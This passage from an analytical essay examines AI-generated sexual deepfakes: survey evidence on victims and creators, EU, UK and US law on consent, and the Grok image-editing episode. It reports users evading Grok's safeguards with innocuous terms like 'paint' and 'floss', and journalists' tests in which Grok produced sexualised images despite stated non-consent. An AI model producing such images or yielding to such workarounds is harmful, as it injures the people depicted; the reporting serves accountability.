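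Every participant had just read that the image was on social media, so nobody rated an image that stayed on one person's phone. The results therefore don't show that the public thinks a secret picture is almost as bad as a public one. People may find it hard to say how much of the harm came from each step once both have happened. The older comparison between private use and sharing is better evidence about the student's picture, although it is less direct than asking about a file that nobody else will ever see.

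### Women, men and the person in the picture

Men and women differ both in what they report about themselves and in how they judge others:

| Question | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered an image to show them nude or sexual | 6.6% | 9.4% | Umbach and colleagues, 2025 |
| Someone made a pornographic deepfake video of them | 0.7% | 1.6% | Umbach and colleagues, 2024 |
| They made a pornographic deepfake of someone else | 0.6% | 1.5% | Umbach and colleagues, 2024 |
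| Harm to the victim from making the image (out of 5) | 4.23 | 3.98 | Eaton and colleagues |
| Harm to the victim from sharing the image (out of 5) | 4.28 | 4.01 | Eaton and colleagues |

The first two rows are surprising, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI-generated intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls. Both may be true, since a survey counts each person once, while a count of images can include thousands of the same actress. Men are also frequent targets of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays. Umbach and colleagues point out that women may also be less likely to find out about images of themselves, since some perpetrators share them privately to bond with their friends.

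Victimization rates also don't measure how much victims suffer. Across all types of image-based abuse in the ten-country survey, female victims were 1.69 times as likely as male victims to report damage to their mental health, and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Male victims were more likely to say they were fine with the abuse. One reason for caution about that result is that a Mexican man said he had told no one and done nothing so that people wouldn't see him as weak.

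In the experiment by Eaton and colleagues, participants rated the harm to a man slightly lower than the harm to a woman in the same situation. Real male victims also report less harm than female victims on average, but an onlooker who relied on that average would underestimate the harm to any man who was badly affected. The participant's own gender made a bigger difference than the victim's. Women rated the harm about a quarter of a point higher than men did, whether the victim was a man or a woman. Men's average ratings were still close to 4 out of 5, so the typical man in the study thought the image was harmful.

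Americans also rated the harm of making an image lower on average (3.96) than people in the United Kingdom (4.17) and Australia (4.19), and they blamed victims somewhat more. They rated the harm lower when the image showed a Black woman (3.78) than when it showed an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). The researchers had predicted this result, which makes it more credible, but they found no such difference in the other two countries or in judgments about sharing. The study used one artificial face for each group, so participants may have been reacting to something about the face other than race. If the result holds up, a company that based its rule on the average American onlooker's judgment would give Black women less protection for reasons unrelated to what the picture did to them.

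### How creators explain themselves

Flynn and colleagues also interviewed ten creators, eight men and two women aged 22 to 53. All ten had made and shared sexual deepfakes, and seven had also misused real intimate images.

Several creators gave curiosity as a motive, which none of the victims had suggested. Nova described a "little God like buzz" at seeing what was possible. Deon used AI tools at work and wanted to try making such images with them. Louis enjoyed his friends' admiration for the technique and insisted that the group was not "anti-women". Luca thought it was funny to make fake videos for his male friends' stag parties that showed them having sex with other men, and to have some of the pictures printed on T-shirts.

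Others wanted to do damage. Eugene set up fake dating profiles of an ex-partner who had cheated on him and filled the profiles' private folders with sexual deepfakes. "He deserved this," he told the interviewer. After a break-up, Jesse sent altered images of a female employee to WhatsApp groups from their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. He said he had been out of control with anger but fully aware of the harm he might cause.

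Creators tend to play the harm down, but for different reasons and to different degrees. In Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025), Flynn describes a "clear disconnect" between many participants' view that sexual deepfakes are harmful and their reluctance to see harm in their own. Many blamed the victim or the technology. Jesse and Eugene, by contrast, each chose the pictures because they would hurt. A vengeful creator and his victim may largely agree on the amount of harm. A creator who was only curious or joking differs most in his judgment from the person depicted, and he is also the most likely to describe his request to a provider as innocent.

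Victims sometimes play down the harm too. According to the summary of the interviews in Culture Reframed's *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, minimising helped creators justify themselves and helped victims cope. This makes the "no impact" answers in the ten-country survey harder to interpret. Some of those respondents were surely unaffected, but others may only have been telling themselves so, and their answers would look the same.

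None of the ten creators had kept the pictures private. In the ten-country survey, 1.0% of respondents admitted making pornographic deepfakes and 0.7% admitted sharing them. The difference is small and the margins of error overlap, but it suggests some makers keep their pictures private. How these makers would explain themselves is unknown.

Children make such images too. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. A whole class may know about the same incident, so this figure doesn't measure how many minors are creators or victims. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that adolescents often make these images without understanding the full consequences. If so, a teenage requester's belief that a picture is harmless is particularly poor evidence that it is.

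### Do onlookers underestimate the harm?

In each of the three countries in the experiment, participants rated the harm of sexual deepfakes at roughly 4 out of 5 on average, and at least half of the respondents in each of ten countries strongly rejected the idea that people shouldn't get upset. Campaigners and researchers often say that the public underestimates this harm, and some of the evidence supports them, such as the tolerance for viewing deepfakes and men's lower harm ratings. But a sizeable minority of victims of image-based abuse described their own experience as neutral or even positive. On these figures alone, someone could just as well argue that onlookers overestimate the harm.

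The figures can't show whether others judge the harm as depicted people do, because they come from different questions about different images. None of these researchers showed a picture both to the person in it and to strangers and asked each how harmful it was. The two papers by Umbach and colleagues use one survey, but victims answered questions about their feelings and losses, mostly after abuse with real images, while the public answered questions about crime and deepfakes. About 2.2% of respondents, or roughly 370 people, had been victims of deepfake pornography, so the attitude figures come almost entirely from people who were imagining the experience. Umbach and colleagues also invited comments on deepfakes, and none of the 1,296 usable ones described the writer's own experience.

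People can misjudge how they would react to a sexual deepfake of themselves. A man who expects to laugh may not find it funny once his employer sees it, and a woman who expects to be devastated may be less upset than she expected if only two friends see it. All of this fieldwork also took place before the Grok episode, which Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, date to December 2025. Seeing sexualised pictures of real people in ordinary social media threads could since have made people more alarmed about them or more used to them.

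Even a perfect comparison of depicted people's ratings with other people's would not show which group is right. If strangers rated a picture's harm 3 out of 5 and the woman in it rated it 5, the strangers might not understand what the picture meant to her family, or she might be wrong about who had seen it.

The surveys are more useful for deciding what to assume when nobody can ask the person depicted. Most people say they would object to a sexual image of themselves made without their consent, so a provider should assume that the classmate objects. This will be wrong for some people, but they lose little because they can still say yes, whereas a classmate who does mind can't refuse a request she has never heard of. For harmless non-sexual pictures, such as the friend on the moon, there is much less evidence, and wrongly assuming an objection would more often block a picture the person would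 have enjoyed.

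## Whom does the law ask about consent, likeness and offence?

Several legislatures already assume that a person objects to a sexual image of herself until she says otherwise. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. England and Wales have made it a crime to create or request such images. Courts that apply these laws decide whether a picture looks real, whether someone could recognise the person in it, whether she agreed to it, and what its maker was trying to do, but they rarely have to decide whether it is harmful. Older privacy laws add the question of whether a reasonable person would find the picture offensive. The depicted person decides whether she consents, but her opinion on most of the other questions is only evidence.

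### What the European ban covers

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5 of the Act, which lists forbidden practices. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Point (ba) forbids marketing in the EU, or using, systems that generate or manipulate, without consent, realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The conditions under which this ban applies differ for companies and users.

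Nobody has to prove that a picture hurt anyone, because the legislature judged the whole category in advance. The regulation's recitals (the explanations that precede its binding articles) describe such material as sexual violence and abuse. A man who says afterwards that he didn't mind a nude fake of himself doesn't make the system that produced it lawful. Some of the harm also falls on people who never appear in a picture. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, supported the ban partly because sexual deepfakes have a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation, though they warned that the ban must not cover legitimate uses.

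A picture counts as realistic if it depicts the person's face, voice or body in a way that looks credible and lifelike to other people. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the real one. A lifelike nude of the classmate on the moon would qualify, although nobody could believe it had happened. Labelling it as AI-generated would not exempt it, because the definition doesn't require anyone to be fooled. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or artistic nudes that are not realistic. A generator may therefore probably turn her holiday photo into a nude that looks like a pencil sketch, even if she objects.

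Whether she is identifiable also depends on other people and what surrounds the picture. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography, social media accounts or official portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. Such a page makes clear who the target is, even if it contains no nude image. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these pages too.

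The recitals list the intimate parts: the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They exclude partly nude images that reveal none of these. The bikini picture therefore probably falls outside the ban, unless the bikini is very small. A picture that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf also falls outside it, although Australian law, unusually, makes some allowance for religious dress. Neither woman's refusal has any effect under this law, because the legislature's list of body parts determines whether her consent is needed.

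Images that the list does cover require the depicted person's consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must apply to that particular generation or manipulation. A woman has not consented to an AI video just because she let a boyfriend take the naked photograph it was made from, or because she wouldn't mind the video. The EU has in effect chosen Benn's requirement of permission over de Ruiter's question of whether the person would object. The recitals let someone else decide in one case: doctors may use such a system for diagnosis or treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

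Article 5(1b) adds an exception for edits that neither expose more of the intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity. The recitals give three examples: changing the background, adding a text heading and improving the contrast. Such edits are often harmless, but a heading could be the woman's full name, and a new background could be her office. She might well consider that worse than the original nude, but a court applying the exception would have no reason to ask her, because neither condition depends on her view.

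### Companies, users and proof of consent

Almost any capable image generator could produce a nude of a real person if someone tried hard enough. To avoid banning them all, Article 5(1a) makes it unlawful to put a system on the market only if it meets one of two conditions:

1. Producing such images is the system's intended purpose.
2. Its design, training or features make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse.

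A dedicated nudification app meets the first condition. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that the second covers general-purpose generators whose providers fail to build in reasonable safeguards. Another firm, Cooley, notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

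Regulators and courts decide whether safeguards are adequate. Under the recitals, they are to consider the state of the art, known misuse and foreseeable ways around the protections, but there is no permitted failure rate. OpenAI's published failure rates therefore can't settle the question on their own, and they cover every kind of forbidden image, not just nudes. Because regulators compare a company's safeguards with the best available, the industry's progress helps to set the standard. The people depicted have no formal part in the decision, though their reports of misuse can show that a safeguard isn't working.

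The ban judges users by their purpose. A user who asks for an ordinary beach scene and gets an unexpected nude has not broken it, even if the generator should have had better safeguards. The woman in the picture may be just as upset as if he had asked for it. The regulation is less clear about a user who wrongly believes that the woman consented. He intended to make the image, but perhaps not to make it without her consent.

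The ban on use also covers fewer people than it appears to. It applies to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A student who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photo therefore seems to fall outside it, although Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that anyone who uses an app for this purpose is covered. A separate EU directive of 2024 requires member states to criminalise certain sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only if the maker then makes them accessible to the public and this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states can go further, but if they don't, the company that supplied the tool may face a large fine for a picture the student requested and kept secret, even though the student faces no penalty.

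The veto also depends on someone checking whether the depicted person has used it. For systems intended to make intimate images, the recitals call for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" but don't prescribe a method. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the two new prohibitions until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could specify what counts as proof of consent.

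Existing practice is poor. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. The sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that researchers uploaded a lifelike AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. Eight removed some of her clothes, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only consent check was a box the user ticked to confirm having the necessary permission. The sites accepted this claim as proof of consent, even though the woman did not exist and nobody could have given permission.

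### Crimes of making, requesting and publishing

Unlike the EU ban, which regulates a product, criminal law punishes a person, so legislatures usually require more proof of what that person did and thought. The United States' Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish a "digital forgery" online. For an image of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly published a sexual or nude fake of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The fake must not show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, or a matter of public concern. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended to cause harm or that the publication caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

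A fake counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic image. Jurors apply this legal standard at trial, and it is narrower than the EU's definition. The lifelike nude on the moon is realistic in the European sense, but a jury could find that no reasonable person would take it for a real photograph. A jury might correctly find the same about a crude fake that a victim's colleagues believed because of what the sender told them, even though the victim had lost her reputation.

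The requirement of harm makes the depicted person's account matter in a way it doesn't under the EU ban. If a defendant wasn't trying to hurt her, her evidence about lost sleep or lost work may decide whether he committed a crime, though the jury can still disbelieve her or blame something else for her distress. If she found the picture funny and says so in court, the prosecution may fail even though she never agreed to it, whereas the absence of consent would be enough under the EU ban.

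Two other parts of the American offence depend even less on the depicted person's judgment. One is whether the image concerns the public, and a politician who considers a sexual fake an outrage has no special authority over that question. The other is whether the person had already exposed the same things commercially, which might count against Kirkpatrick's porn actor, whose published scene someone recreates with a body double.

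The Act punishes threats to publish a fake if the aim is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. This could help people like those in the Australian interviews who were threatened before anyone had made a picture. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake but keeps it private. Platforms also have to remove images on request, whether or not anyone has been convicted.

In England and Wales, a crime can occur before an image is shared. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to deliberately make or request an intimate image of someone who has not consented, unless the defendant reasonably believed they had. Only magistrates' courts can try these offences, which limits the sentence. The prosecution does not have to show whether the student wanted sexual gratification, revenge or a laugh.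 He could be guilty if he made a realistic nude of his adult classmate and deleted it a minute later, before anyone else saw it.

The requester's belief that the classmate consented matters in English law, but only if it is reasonable. Suppose she had asked him for such a picture last month and he thought that she still wanted one. A court would consider the circumstances, including anything he had done to find out whether she did. A sincere belief that women who post holiday photos welcome this sort of attention would not help him. The rule leaves a small gap in the classmate's veto, because he commits no crime if she refuses but he has good reason to think that she agreed.

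Here too, whether an image qualifies depends on how it looks. The statute refers to a "purported" intimate image, which must look like a photograph or film of the person and appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The English definition of an intimate state goes further than the EU's list because it includes breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear. It doesn't mention swimwear, so a court would have to decide whether the bikini in the picture is close enough to underwear.

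Britain has also created offences aimed at the tools that generate intimate images, in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on these offences. A developer can build a nudification tool before anyone has uploaded a photo, when there is not yet a pictured person to ask for consent. The law may soon cover other images too. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) announced that ministers were considering what further action to take against emerging forms of degrading online behaviour. "Degrading" would be harder to define than a list of body parts, and someone would have to judge which images fit the definition.

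Other countries differ in how they treat making, sharing and viewing sexual deepfakes. Bailie reports that South Korea punishes creating one with up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one with up to three. Australia's federal offence covers transmission, with a maximum of six years, or seven if the person also created or altered the material. Australia's approach is closer to public opinion in the ten-country survey, whose respondents thought sharing a deepfake deserved punishment more than viewing one did.

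### What would a reasonable person find highly offensive?

Most of the disputed pictures are not nude, and an American who objects to one may have to rely on the privacy torts, which are civil wrongs a person can sue over. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, describes four. One, appropriation of a person's name or likeness, is closely related to publicity rights. The others are intrusion into someone's private affairs, publicity given to private facts, and publicity that places someone in a false light. Each of these three requires something that "would be highly offensive to a reasonable person".

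The legal test is whether the defendant treated the plaintiff badly enough for a reasonable person to take serious offence. This isn't offence in Feinberg's sense, so a reader who finds a picture disgusting has no claim. An unusually sensitive plaintiff can lose even if nobody doubts her distress, and an unusually tough one can win.

The *Restatement*'s commentary on false light refers to the reaction of a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, rather than that of an average stranger. That could make a great difference to a woman who always covers her hair in public. A juror who has never thought about headscarves would have to consider how a reasonable woman with her commitments would feel about a realistic picture of her without one. Her testimony, and perhaps that of others who share her religion, would inform the juror's judgment but not replace it.

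Each tort also has requirements that generated images may not meet. Someone who edits a photo that a woman posted publicly has probably not intruded on anything private, and a false scene does not reveal a private fact. False light fits better, but the defendant must normally have known that the impression was false, or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and have spread it to the public at large. Showing the bikini picture to three friends would not usually be enough. Several states, including Texas and Florida, don't recognise false light. The classmate may therefore have no claim over a private picture, even if every reasonable person would find it highly offensive.

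### Control of one's image in European human rights law

European courts more often start from the depicted person's control over her image. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has failed to protect it. The Court therefore reviews how national courts handled the dispute, rather than ruling directly against a photographer or magazine.

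In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), Princess Caroline of Monaco complained about magazine photos of her shopping, riding and on holiday. German courts had held that someone so famous must tolerate most pictures taken in public places. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It held that the decisive factor was what the photos contributed to a debate of general interest, and that readers' curiosity wasn't enough. It found that these photos contributed nothing, since she held no official post and they showed only her private life.

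She lost a second case in 2012. A magazine had illustrated an article about the illness of her father, Prince Rainier, with a photo of her and her husband on a skiing holiday. The German courts had accepted that the reigning prince's health was a matter of general interest and that the photo was sufficiently linked to it. The Strasbourg court approved of how they had weighed the interests. It called a person's image one of the chief attributes of personality and said people have a right to control its use, including by refusing publication. She had refused in both cases but won only one, because the outcome depended on what the judges decided the public had reason to see.

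The Court went further in *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), which is more relevant to pictures that nobody shares. A photographer at a private clinic in Athens took two pictures of a newborn in a sterile unit that only medical staff were supposed to enter. He then offered the pictures to the mother, but the parents had not agreed to the photography, and the clinic refused to give them the negatives. The pictures were harmless in themselves and nobody had published them. The baby could not have been aware of them.

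The Court still found a violation of Article 8. It held that control over one's image normally includes the right to object when someone else records, keeps or reproduces it. If people could object only at publication, the photographer would already hold something essential to their personality, and they could not control what he did with it. Because the baby was too young to decide, his parents held the right to give or refuse consent.

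This resembles Kirkpatrick's view that people can have authority over their likeness even when its use causes no detectable harm. It gives the classmate a better argument against the secret bikini picture than either the EU ban or the American torts do. However, the photographer had recorded a real baby in a protected place. A student who uploads a public photo has at least reproduced and kept the classmate's image, but a requester who typed only a celebrity's name has recorded nobody, and extending the right to that case would take a further argument. Freedom of expression would also weigh much more heavily against the politician's objection to the shoe-polishing picture than it did against the parents' objection.

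### When does a picture count as personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats these pictures as information. It applies to information about an identified or identifiable living person, and a false image can qualify as easily as a true one. A person is identifiable if someone could find out who she is by means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Council of the European Union kept this wording in a 2026 compromise text for a proposed reform of the GDPR. A stranger may not recognise the person in a headless nude, but a distinctive tattoo or a username in the caption can be enough to identify her. The test is whether others could identify the person depicted, not whether she recognises herself.

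Under the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so the person pictured does not always have a veto. A company can instead rely on its own or someone else's legitimate interests, unless that person's interests or rights outweigh them. The company weighs the two sides first, and a regulator or court can overrule it. So an app that puts people into birthday scenes might lawfully process a photo of a user's friend without asking the friend, but an app that generates nudes could hardly justify doing the same.

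The student would probably never reach that comparison, because the GDPR exempts individuals who use personal data for purely personal or household activities, such as keeping an address book. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar exemption in an earlier law did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a personal website, because anyone on the internet could read it. By that reasoning, the student loses the exemption if he posts the bikini picture publicly and probably keeps it if he shows nobody. Sharing the picture in a large group chat is harder to classify.

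The exemption thus depends on how widely the picture is shared, not on how much the classmate would mind. But it protects only the student. The GDPR's recitals state that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so the provider can't rely on the exemption. Regulators are also concerned about more than nudity. Biometric Update reports that a joint statement by 61 data protection authorities on generated images of real people mentioned "defamatory depictions" and other harmful content as well as intimate images.

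### Why a child's consent is no defence

In the Greek case, the parents could decide whether a photographer kept an ordinary picture of their baby. Neither a parent nor a child can authorise a sexual picture of the child. Point (bb) of the EU ban, unlike point (ba), contains no exception for consent. It refers to the definitions in a 2011 directive, which defines a child as anyone below 18. The American offence of publishing a digital forgery of a minor has no consent element either. It requires intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire.

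The usual explanation is that children cannot understand the consequences well enough for their agreement to make the act permissible, and that an adult or an older child could pressure them into it. This is a convincing reason to disregard an eight-year-old's agreement, but less convincing for a girl of 17, who in many countries may lawfully consent to sex. However, a picture lasts longer than a sexual encounter, and she can't know who will have it in ten years.

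According to the ban's recitals, such material also risks normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children, a reason that doesn't depend on the child's understanding. If so, the picture endangers other children, and the child it shows cannot accept that risk for them. The same reason applies to wholly synthetic images, which show no real child who could consent. Definitions of this material therefore often rely on what viewers see. In England and Wales, a computer-made image counts as an image of a child if the predominant impression it gives is of a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. If a 20-year-old woman agreed to an AI picture that made her look 14, her consent would not protect its maker.

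Point (bb) has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence. It allows police to handle or generate such material for investigations, and companies to test whether their own systems can be made to produce it. The defence depends on the work's official or protective function, so it applies whether or not a depicted person agreed.

A law that ignores consent can make offenders of the young people it is meant to protect, such as two 17-year-olds who make an intimate picture together. The 2011 directive lets member states exempt such material if the young people have reached the age of sexual consent, agreed to it and keep it for their own private use, provided that no abuse was involved. Point (bb) does not repeat that option for AI systems. A rule without exceptions is easier to defend for an image generator than for a court, because a court has both teenagers in front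 of it, while a provider serving millions of strangers can't tell a couple from a boy who has coerced his classmate.

| Question | Law | Whose judgment settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image look real? | EU ban | A regulator or court, by whether the face, voice or body is credible |
| Could it pass for an authentic image? | Take It Down Act | A jury, applying the standard of a reasonable person |
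| Is the person identifiable? | GDPR | A regulator or court, by how others could work out who she is |
| Did the person agree to the image? | EU ban | The depicted adult |
| Was it reasonable to believe that she agreed? | Creation and request offences in England and Wales | The court, considering what the requester knew and did |
| What was the system used for? | EU ban, for professional users | A regulator or court, from evidence of the user's purpose |
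| Were the safeguards adequate? | EU ban, for providers | A regulator or court, by comparison with the state of the art |
| Did publication cause harm, or did the publisher intend it to? | Take It Down Act | A jury, with the depicted person as a witness |
| Is it highly offensive? | US privacy torts | A jury, applying the standard of a reasonable person |
| Does the public's interest outweigh her refusal? | Article 8 of the European Convention | National judges, subject to review in Strasbourg |
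| May someone keep an ordinary photo of a baby? | Article 8 of the European Convention | Normally the parents |
| May someone make a sexual image of a child? | EU ban and child protection laws | The legislature, with no general exception for the child's or parents' consent |

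## How much should the requester's purpose and word count?

The laws on intimate images leave companies to decide about most other pictures of real people, probably including the classmate in a bikini, the politician polishing shoes and the friend on the moon. Only the requester can say what a picture is for, and often only the requester claims to know whether the person in it has agreed. The purpose can rightly change what a provider allows, especially when it is clear from the picture itself. An unsupported claim of consent should change very little, because a requester without consent can make the same claim just as easily.

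### The case for trusting requesters

Someone who thinks that a head of government serves an oil company can express that opinion in writing, in a drawing or by asking an image generator for a picture. If the picture needed the politician's permission, the people with most reason to fear criticism could block it. A provider that refuses every realistic picture of a politician has the same effect. Artists can make a similar complaint, because they have long used real faces without permission in collage, parody and portraiture, and neither they nor a company's policy staff can tell in advance which works will be worth having.

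Requesters have their strongest case when they are editing pictures of themselves. Suppose a woman who has had a mastectomy uploads her own photo and asks to see how she would look in a bikini. A filter that blocks every revealing edit of a real person would not protect her from anyone, and it would override the consent of the person depicted, which Benn and Kirkpatrick think matters. Much the same argument applies when two friends have agreed on a joke image.

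Companies easily miss what is lost when they wrongly refuse a request. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang describes how OpenAI moved in March 2025 from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm. Excessive refusals prevent ideas and friendly exchanges, and nobody reports their absence. Jang adds that after each launch the staff discovered uses they had never imagined, which gave them reason to distrust their own sense of what people needed. A provider may well hear from a woman whose face appears on a nude body, but it probably won't hear from the family that wanted a silly retirement card and gave up.

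OpenAI also let purpose matter for hate symbols. A swastika can belong in a history lesson, so the company was working on ways to detect harmful uses instead of banning the symbol outright. For decisions involving people under 18, it chose stronger protections and accepted that they would block more.

All this gives a provider good reason not to impose its employees' taste on requesters, but much less reason to let requesters decide for the people depicted. A company can ask whether the person in a picture agrees to it without judging the picture's merit, which leaves the decision to her rather than its staff. OpenAI did something similar when it let public figures opt out of being shown. Wrongly refusing a request is also a smaller mistake than wrongly allowing one, because the requester can usually rephrase, try another tool or hire an artist, whereas nobody can recall a picture that has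 spread. The difference shrinks when timing matters, as with a satirical picture on the day before an election.

A requester may also promise never to share the picture. The provider can't check that, and he may change his mind after a break-up.

### Purposes that show in the picture

A provider can only infer a requester's purpose from the prompt, any photo supplied, and what the requester chooses to say about them. The shoe-polishing picture criticises a politician whoever asked for it and whatever they privately wanted, so a provider can treat it as political comment without trusting the requester. But the bikini picture could be used equally well for a joke, revenge or blackmail. The student may sincerely mean it as a joke, as some of the creators in the Australian interviews did, but that doesn't change what the classmate has agreed to.

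Requesters sometimes admit a bad purpose, and a provider should believe them. Someone who writes that the woman in the photo has refused, or that the picture will humiliate her, would gain nothing by lying, because the admission makes the provider less likely to produce the picture. People do have a reason to say she agreed, whether or not she did, since that makes the picture more likely. Providers should therefore believe admissions much more readily than assurances. In January 2026, reporters tested whether Grok gave admissions any weight.

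### How Grok came to edit strangers' photos

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok's image feature developed. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. X Corp., xAI's sister company, runs the social network X. Grok could make images from August 2024. In spring 2025, the @Grok account began to generate, and then edit, images for anyone who asked in a thread on X. A new model in July 2025, Grok Imagine, was better at keeping the original person's face. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other users had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it back to X.

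When someone asked @Grok for a picture in a public thread, the reply was public by default, so followers of the woman in it might see it beneath her post. Pictures made in the separate Grok app or on its website stayed private unless the user shared a link.

Within days, many users were asking for revealing edits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says Grok typically refused to make nudes but complied when users asked to see the person in revealing clothes. X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". If so, a check on the prompt alone would have missed many of these requests, and a check on the finished picture mattered more. The companies said they began investigating on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls in sexualised clothing,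 estimating their ages at 12 to 16.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while about 83.5 million people used the chatbot each month by the end of the year. A team that size could not have reviewed individual requests, so in practice the requester's wishes decided most cases.

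### How researchers counted the pictures

The best-known estimates come from two reviews of what Grok posted on X. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of posts contained sexualised images of women, which gives the figure of 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made gave about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January.

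The estimate for children depends on far fewer images. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Scaling these up produced the widely quoted estimate of about 23,000. A few dozen wrong classifications would change that estimate a great deal. One of the images altered a child's "before-school selfie" to show her in a bikini, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says it was still on X on 15 January.

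None of these figures measures the number of non-consensual images. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes CCDH's caution that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. The total would include a swimwear model's edits of her own picture, and might include images of invented women. Such cases are unlikely to make up most of the three million images, and consent is irrelevant for the images of children, but the number of adults depicted without their consent remains unknown. xAI could not supply that number either. It told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable method for counting harmful deepfakes from its standalone service.

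### Restrictions and tests

X first put the responsibility on requesters. It warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Hodge, 2026, *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*). On 9 January, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called "monetizing abuse". Payment may make a requester easier to trace, but it doesn't show whether the person in the photo agreed.

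On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Accounts differ on the scope of the block. Hodge describes it as applying only where such pictures were illegal, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says that X blocked edits worldwide and varied its restrictions by jurisdiction only for newly generated pictures. The narrower rule lets the requester decide wherever no law forbids such pictures. If it also depends on the requester's location, it doesn't protect a woman in London from a man in a country without such a law.

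The flood of images on X did subside. According to the Canadian report's summary of their work, researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the images they sampled from the last week of December, and in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before the 14 January announcement. The paywall, the bad publicity or earlier fixes may have caused it, and it shows little about images that users made in private.

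For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters, six men and three women, tested private requests to the Grok chatbot. They submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, falsely claiming that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 further prompts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the batches were small enough for chance to explain the fall.

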